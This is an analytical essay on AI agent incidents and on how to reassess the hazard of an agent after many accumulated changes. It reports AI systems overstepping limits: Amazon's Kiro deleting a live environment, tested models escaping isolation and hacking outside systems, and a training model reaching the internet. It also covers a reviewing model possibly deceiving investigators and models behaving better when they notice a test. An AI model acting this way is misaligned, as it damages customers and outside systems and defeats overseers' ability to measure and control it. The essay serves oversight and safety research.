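METR had much more access than outsiders usually get, including about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI set the dates, and nearly all the records came from 7 July onwards, after the decision to resume. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies among the matters outside the agreed scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

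The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found that Sol made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that Sol had been deceptive. With a few days to review so much material, METR checked only samples by hand. Agreement between METR's and OpenAI's accounts is weaker evidence than agreement between independent accounts, because OpenAI supplied METR's data and METR's findings informed OpenAI's report.

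### Amazon, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, customers in one region lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows them what they spend on Amazon's cloud. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* reports that the outage was in mainland China and lasted about 13 hours. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

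Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. Somebody had set up a role (a set of permissions) incorrectly, and Amazon says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it.

If the newspaper's account is right, both explanations can be true, because the outage required both a tool that would delete the environment and permissions that let it. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but a person might have been much less likely to try. Testing this would require comparing how often Kiro and human engineers delete a live environment when they have equal access.

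Amazon now requires a second person's review for access to live systems. This fits Amazon's explanation of the cause, and would also limit what an AI tool can do without human oversight. Amazon and a senior employee quoted by The Decoder disagree on the number of outages. The employee reported seeing "at least two", both small but "entirely foreseeable", while Amazon says the report of a second event affecting its cloud business is entirely false.

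### The limits of self-reporting

Outsiders helped bring all four cases to light. Users complained about GPT-4o and Claude Code, Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents, and a newspaper reported the Amazon outage. A combination of changes that did harm without annoying customers or alerting a victim would be much less likely to be reported. Like accident investigations, these reports also leave out the combinations that did no harm. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, each combining many adjustments, and its account is about the one that went wrong.

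A company also has an interest in how people explain its failures. Blaming a combination of causes implies that nobody made a terrible decision, and calling the combination rare implies that customers needn't expect another. Blaming "user error" protects the product by putting the fault on the user. Fortune (2026) describes internal Amazon documents, seen by other news organisations, that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Somebody reportedly deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon says that only one of them involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI. An outsider can't tell whether the deletion was a cover-up or an ordinary correction.

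More recent explanations give less detail. In November 2026 the head of Irregular, a firm that had overseen security tests for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, blamed human error and time pressure for several incidents in which models under test got onto the internet and, in some cases, hacked outside systems. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* notes that he has disclosed few technical details. He said that someone had set up the isolation incorrectly and that the models had not subverted it. As with Amazon, a missing barrier explains how the models could reach outside systems, but not why they attacked them. Microsoft attributed an outage that month to a combination of a software defect, a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026).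 That account is preliminary and concerns ordinary software.

Technical reports also contain little about the pressures on the people who make decisions. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in October 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by Mowshowitz, quotes him as explaining that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough and that the problem lay in their culture as well as in rules and laws. This is one critic's view, though it is informed by his experience of producing such reports.

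Even so, the reports contain facts that no outsider could have discovered and that a company protecting its image might have left out. OpenAI disclosed that it had overruled its testers' doubts about GPT-4o and that staff had let a suspicious test continue on 27 June. Anthropic disclosed that its own experiments had hidden a bug. Such admissions are more credible than the companies' claims about what would have prevented the failures, because they reflect badly on the companies.

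The causal claims are the weakest part of these reports, since the companies seldom tested them by restoring one change at a time. OpenAI withdrew the whole GPT-4o update, and its later 100-fold measurement changed two settings together. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, ideally with ablations of a model's training data. That would take a lot of computing for a large model, because each test means repeating some of its training. Other conditions would be much easier to test. For example, OpenAI could run the same cybersecurity evaluation in a sealed environment without the impossible tasks, then restore those tasks and cut off contact between the agents instead.

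## How to assess accumulated changes in an AI deployment pipeline

Nobody seems to have published a complete, tested procedure for finding out how a long series of changes has affected an AI agent's hazard rate. The agent's owners can still assemble one from methods that reactor operators, device regulators and AI researchers use. They can set a baseline, record every change, compare the whole agent with the baseline, look for paths to harm that the changes have completed, test combinations of changes, release changes in stages, and decide in advance what will trigger a full reassessment. Fair evidence supports several of these steps, but no study seems to have compared agents whose owners follow all of them with agents whose owners don't.

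Suppose a company fully assessed its coding agent in January and had made ten changes to it by October. Each changed setting can be in its January or October state, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible configurations. The last column shows how six test configurations can cover the ten changes. Configuration 1 is January's agent.

| Setting | January | October | Test configurations with October's setting |
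|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Old version | New version | 2, 3, 4 |
| Standing instructions | Long | Short | 2, 3, 5 |
| Command line | Off | On | 2, 3, 6 |
| Web pages | A few trusted sites | Any site | 2, 5, 6 |
| Password to the customer database | Out of reach | Within reach | 2, 4, 6 |
| Outgoing messages | Blocked | Allowed | 2, 4, 5 |
| Memory | Cleared after each task | Kept | 3, 4, 5 |
| Human approval of published code | Always | Only for large edits | 3, 4, 6 |
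| Monitoring | Every action | A sample of actions | 3, 5, 6 |
| Number of agents | One | Five, sharing files | 4, 5, 6 |

### Fix a baseline

The owners should keep January's configuration as the fixed baseline, along with the test tasks, starting files, scoring program and number of runs needed to repeat the assessment. Otherwise a better result in October might only mean that someone made the tests easier. The owners should also set an absolute limit on harm, because an agent can stay close to a baseline that was already too dangerous.

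This step fails if the supplier withdraws January's model, because nobody can then run the baseline. The owners can partly guard against this by running the old and new models on the same tasks while both are available. This gives them a measured comparison of the two models, though it won't cover any tools they add later.

### Record every change

Reviewers can't assess the combined effect of changes that nobody recorded. AgentRiskBOM, Dutta and Moharir's inventory of what an agent can reach, remember, change and delegate, is meant to provide a record. It is a structured file, so a program can compare any two versions field by field, whether they are consecutive or months apart. Owners who want to keep a prompt secret can store a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. They can also mark a field as unknown, so that reviewers at least know where the gaps are.

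Dutta and Moharir evaluated their inventory, AgentRiskBOM, on 13 open-source agents and 52 risk scenarios. By their count, it covers 14 of 16 relevant capabilities, while three existing kinds of inventory cover between one and two. It had the fields needed to identify every applicable category of risk, while an ordinary software inventory had them for 10.5 per cent of categories and one designed for AI models had them for 20.9 per cent. These scores mostly confirm that AgentRiskBOM has the fields Dutta and Moharir consider necessary, since they also chose the capabilities and decided which fields each risk requires.

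The inventory also produces a risk score, which is less reliable than the list of changes. When Dutta and Moharir scored the agents with a second formula, the rankings were similar (a correlation of 0.73), but the formulas gave an agent the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", only 46 per cent of the time. An owner could use the score to choose which agent to review first, but not to estimate a hazard rate. More worryingly, on a 100-point scale for how well investigators could reconstruct an incident, coding agents averaged 34.6 and agents that search document collections averaged 21.0.

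AgentRiskBOM's comparison program can spot only edits to the record, so it would miss a tool that somebody installed without declaring it. A system can also change without any action by the company. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, points out that suppliers often update models without notice, outside tools change, and long-running agents accumulate memories that alter their behaviour. Iyer cites a study that measured a shift in the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023. Iyer would replace the change record with a change detector, but I think owners need both, because a detector can show that behaviour has shifted without showing why.

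A simple way to detect changes is to rerun the same tasks every day. When Zhao and colleagues replayed logged episodes with the same inputs and random seeds, an unchanged model reproduced every episode, while a new model reproduced none of 99. A single mismatch can therefore reveal a replaced model if the owners control the seeds and the way the model runs. Owners who rent a model usually lack that control, so they have to compare how often a behaviour occurs before and after a change. To reliably detect a rise in an unwanted behaviour from 10 to 15 per cent, they would need about 680 runs before the change and 680 after it.

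### Look for newly completed paths to harm

Once the record is complete, the owners can compare October's whole configuration with January's and ask which harmful outcomes have become possible. They should list actions instead of tools. Many search tools allow the same action, while a single connection to a code-hosting service allows several (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*). "Can send text outside the company" is therefore a more useful entry than the name of an email program.

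For each outcome they want to prevent, the owners then write rules like Spera's, listing abilities that together make it possible. The coding agent has a path much like the office assistant's payroll leak:

{reads any web page, can reach the password, can send text out} → a stranger gets the password

The agent met none of these conditions in January but all three in October. It may also be able to send text out through the command line, so blocking messages again might not stop it. A program can check every pair and trio of changes against the rules almost instantly.

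However, the program can check only the rules that people have written. Khoo and colleagues recommend a register of risks, but each of their worked examples traces a risk to one element of the agent, so owners would have to add risks that come from combinations of elements. A workshop modelled on CCHAZID, the industrial review of creeping change, could bring in people who use the agent every day and know what it does in practice. If most of the flagged combinations turn out to be harmless, as they did when Wang and colleagues checked pairs of agent skills, reviewers may start to approve them without looking.

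### Find out what existing logs can settle

Before paying for new tests, owners can check how much their logs already reveal about the next change they want to make. Zhao and colleagues replay each logged episode up to the first point where the proposed change would have made a difference. There are three possible results:

- **The change makes no difference.** The recorded outcome stands.
- **The change would have stopped the agent.** The log can settle this case if it records when any harm occurred, because the stop would have prevented only later harm.
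- **The agent would have carried on differently.** The log doesn't contain what would have happened next. Owners have to find matching episodes, restart the agent from a saved state, or accept a range of possible answers.

The timing of harm is easy to leave out of a log, but leaving it out can weaken the safety limit that researchers are able to certify. In one test of a change that would stop some episodes, researchers used a log that recorded harm step by step to certify that no more than 6.4 per cent of episodes would involve harm. When the log recorded only whether harm had occurred at some point, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9 per cent.

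The researchers would approve a change only if they could be confident that harm, defined as breaking a rule of the test environment, would occur in no more than 25 per cent of episodes and that the agent would still complete at least 37 per cent of its tasks. They could not tell from their log of 7,200 episodes whether two of the changes met these conditions. With either change, the agent would have continued the episode differently.

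| Evidence about harm | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Log of 7,200 episodes alone | Between 24.4% and 34.5% | Between 10.0% and 45.1% |
| Log plus new runs from saved states | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live runs, for comparison | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision, with new runs or live | Reject | Approve |

The new runs used 15 per cent as many calls to the agent as testing both changes live, and half as many as a smaller live test that would usually have reached the same decisions. However, the researchers worked out the size of that smaller test afterwards.

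Restarted agents must behave like live ones. Suppose 40 per cent of episodes need new runs and the true rate of harm is two percentage points below the limit. If restarting changes the outcome in 5 per cent of those runs, the estimated rate could be off by two percentage points (0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02), which is the whole gap, and extra runs would not fix the error.

The method is much less useful for a new model. One new model acted differently in all 99 logged episodes, so the log couldn't be used to determine any of its outcomes. Replay also assumes that everything except the proposed change stays the same, so January's logs can't be used to predict the behaviour of October's agent. Owners can use October's logs to assess an eleventh change, but this only compares the agent with its latest version, so they would still need a separate comparison with January. The experiments were also fairly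 narrow. They used one family of open models in two simulated settings, and none of the agents was trying to evade oversight.

### Test combinations

Testing all 1,024 configurations 300 times each would take 307,200 runs. But six configurations are enough to try every pair of settings in all four combinations: both old, both new, only the first new, and only the second new. Engineers call such a set a covering array.

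In the table of settings, configuration 1 has none of the changes. Each change appears in three of the other five configurations, and no two changes have the same three. Any two sets of three drawn from five must overlap, so every pair of changes appears together at least once. Because the sets differ, each change also appears without the other. There are ten ways to choose three configurations from five, so this design can cover up to ten settings. Five configurations could cover at most four settings, so six is the minimum here.

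The six tests may expose a bad pair of changes without identifying it. If the agent does harm in configuration 4, the cause could be any one of the six changes present or any of the 15 pairs they form. Engineers would have to reverse the changes one at a time to find out.

Measuring every individual and pairwise effect takes many more configurations. With ten settings, there are 56 numbers to estimate (one starting rate, ten individual effects and 45 pairwise effects), which requires at least 56 configurations. Standard fractional designs use a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the full set, and the smallest that meets this minimum has 64. But every standard design of that size mixes up the effects of some pairs. For instance, the model and the command line might match (both old or both new) in exactly the configurations where web access and messaging match, so nobody could tell which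 pair had caused an effect. A good design with 128 configurations gives each pair its own pattern. Custom designs can use fewer, but their estimates are harder to separate or less precise.

Both figures are correct. With six configurations, the owners try each pair at least once, and with 128 they can also estimate how much each pair matters.

Either design is safe only if the owners also think about particular dangers. The path to the password requires three changes, and only configuration 2 includes all three. If the owners had assigned the changes to the six tests at random, there would have been a one in four chance that no test included this trio. But in configuration 2 the monitor still checks every action, so it might block a leak that October's weaker monitor would miss. October's actual configuration, with all ten changes, isn't among the six, so the owners should add it as a seventh.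 Pairs of conditions explained most past software failures but not all, so for high-stakes agents it is worth covering every trio, which takes about twice as many configurations.

Each configuration also needs many runs because, as with the accident-free handling of nuclear weapons, a clean record doesn't rule out a serious risk. After 300 runs without harm, the harm rate could still be as high as 0.99 per cent at 95 per cent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/300)). At 100,000 runs a month, that would be almost 1,000 harmful runs.

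Screening takes few runs if a combination makes harm common. When a pair causes harm in 10 per cent of runs, 30 runs give a 96 per cent chance of seeing it, so screening the six configurations takes 180 runs. Measurement takes far more. If harm otherwise occurs in 1 per cent of runs, reliably detecting that one pair of changes doubles the rate would take about 23,000 runs spread over the 128 configurations. Testing all 45 pairs at the usual 5 per cent significance level would also make about two appear to interact by chance.

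The agent's starting conditions also matter, especially now that it keeps its memory and shares files. Zhao and colleagues had one agent begin a task and a second finish it. The second agent broke the rules in 17.8 per cent of runs when tested in a clean workspace, 11.5 per cent in the real relay, and about 11.8 per cent when started from a saved copy of the first agent's work. The clean test overestimated harm here, but it could just as easily underestimate harm elsewhere. Both agents broke the rules in the same relay four times as often as their separate rates would predict if their violations were independent.

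### Release in stages

A gradual release limits the damage from anything the tests missed. How much it limits depends on how quickly the release grows. If *n* runs have passed without harm and the next stage has *k* times as many, the expected number of harmful events in it could be as high as

3/n × kn = 3k

After a stage with no harmful events, the next could therefore have up to about 30 if it is ten times as large, or about six if it is twice as large. These limits are the same whatever the size of the first stage. Even six is too many for an agent that might wipe a customer's records, so a clean early stage can't replace the tests.

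Gradual release fails if the early users never trigger the dangerous condition, as in Google's outage of June 2025. Gradual release also requires a way to stop the system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI reports that it can halt further output from models in its research systems within 35 seconds of a stop command. Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Iyer recommends planning for cases where another team has already acted on the agent's output, since restoring the old agent will not correct that team's records.

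### Set a trigger for full reassessment

Owners should decide what will trigger a full reassessment before they have a release date to protect. For the coding agent, reasonable triggers would be:

- a newly completed path to serious harm
- a new model, or a shift in behaviour that nobody can explain
- ten changes since the last full assessment, however small each one seems
- six months since the last full assessment
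- harmful events clearly more frequent than under the baseline

The numbers are judgements. If ten changes each cause a 5 per cent increase and don't interact, they compound to a 63 per cent increase. An owner who thinks that is too much should choose a smaller number.

A team can easily evade a count of changes by combining ten edits into one "update" or classifying a new permission as a correction, so somebody outside the team should do the counting. After the reassessment, October's configuration becomes the new fixed baseline, but the owners should keep January's results and the absolute limit. Otherwise, they will again be comparing each configuration only with a recent one, though at longer intervals.

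### What company frameworks and laws require

Some AI developers and governments already have rules about when to reassess a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company meets new legal requirements. It covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary.

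| Rule | What prompts a new assessment or report | Do small changes count together? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk is "materially undermined", plus a check every six months for the most capable models | Partly |
| Anthropic | A risk report every three to six months, plus an extra analysis of a "significantly more capable" model | Yes, in the regular reports |
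| EU code of practice | Much the same test and six-monthly check as OpenAI's | Partly |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | A substantial modification | Not explicitly |
| California's law | A new frontier model, or a substantially modified one | Largely up to the developer |

OpenAI's first test is well worded for accumulated change because it depends on whether the original justification still holds, not on the size of the latest edit. The examples include further training and new integrations that materially increase risk. OpenAI also says it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would stop applying. The six-monthly check is weaker because OpenAI can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one, so a model with the same abilities and ten new permissions could go without an update. OpenAI can also skip the update if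 it expects to release a more capable model within a month or considers the model similarly safe or safer under the EU code.

Anthropic's regular reports come closest to covering all accumulated changes. They assess the risk that remains after safeguards, including its overall level, and describe noteworthy changes in safeguards since the previous report and what those changes mean for overall risk. The trigger for an extra analysis is more likely to miss gradual change, because it compares a new model with every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, including in the document that accompanies a release. Ten modest improvements, each with its own document, might never trigger it, but the next regular report should still cover their combined effect within about six months.

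The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when somebody substantially modifies a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A regulator could perhaps treat a series of edits as one modification, but the Act doesn't clearly say so. The EU has postponed these duties. For general-purpose models, European Commission guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. Adding a tool or a permission uses no training compute, so it would not meet this threshold.

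California requires large developers to explain how they determine that a model has changed enough to need a new public report. The law does add up one kind of change, because it counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning along with the original training when determining whether a model is covered as a frontier model. That total doesn't measure how dangerous the model's tools and permissions have become. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

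These rules don't cover most owners of agents. The company policies and the California law concern catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and an ordinary coding assistant usually isn't a high-risk system under the EU Act. A company that rents a model and gives it access to a customer database will normally have to set its own trigger.

### Cost, speed and test awareness

Close oversight is expensive even for the richest developers. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that new monitoring had added about 20 per cent to OpenAI's computing needs. At the time, the company was also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one of its main policies. OpenAI now requires safety cases, with stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, and admits that its new measures slow releases. Skipping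 these safety measures can also cause delays. After a model in training used a network configuration flaw to reach the internet in September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

Assessing a system more often can make each assessment worse. Anthropic (2026) explains that in 2024 it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The longer interval is reasonable if owners run quicker checks in between, but a frequently updated agent service can accumulate dozens of changes in six months.

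Test awareness is harder to solve with money. When Zhao and colleagues told an agent about a new check on its actions, 181 of 400 episodes ended early, more than the logs had predicted. A model that notices a test may also behave differently, which can bias a comparison with a fixed baseline. Suppose that January's and October's models both do harm in 2 per cent of real runs, but behave perfectly whenever they notice a test. If January's model notices 5 per cent of tests and October's notices 40 per cent, the measured rates will be 1.9 and 1.2 per cent. October's model will look more than a third safer, although the two are equally harmful in real use. Owners can run tests with and without an obvious cue to see whether it matters, and can make the tests resemble real work, but a model may still notice something else.

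The value of a full reassessment depends mostly on how bad the harm would be. A service might cause 100 harmful events a month under its baseline and 163 after ten changes. If a $60,000 reassessment lets the owners remove half of the increase for six months, it prevents about 190 events at roughly $320 each. That price is too high if the typical event is the loss of a test file that takes a minute to restore, but very low if it is the leak of a customer database. Recording changes and checking for completed paths cost far less, so owners can do both for every change and save full reassessments for agents that can do serious damage.
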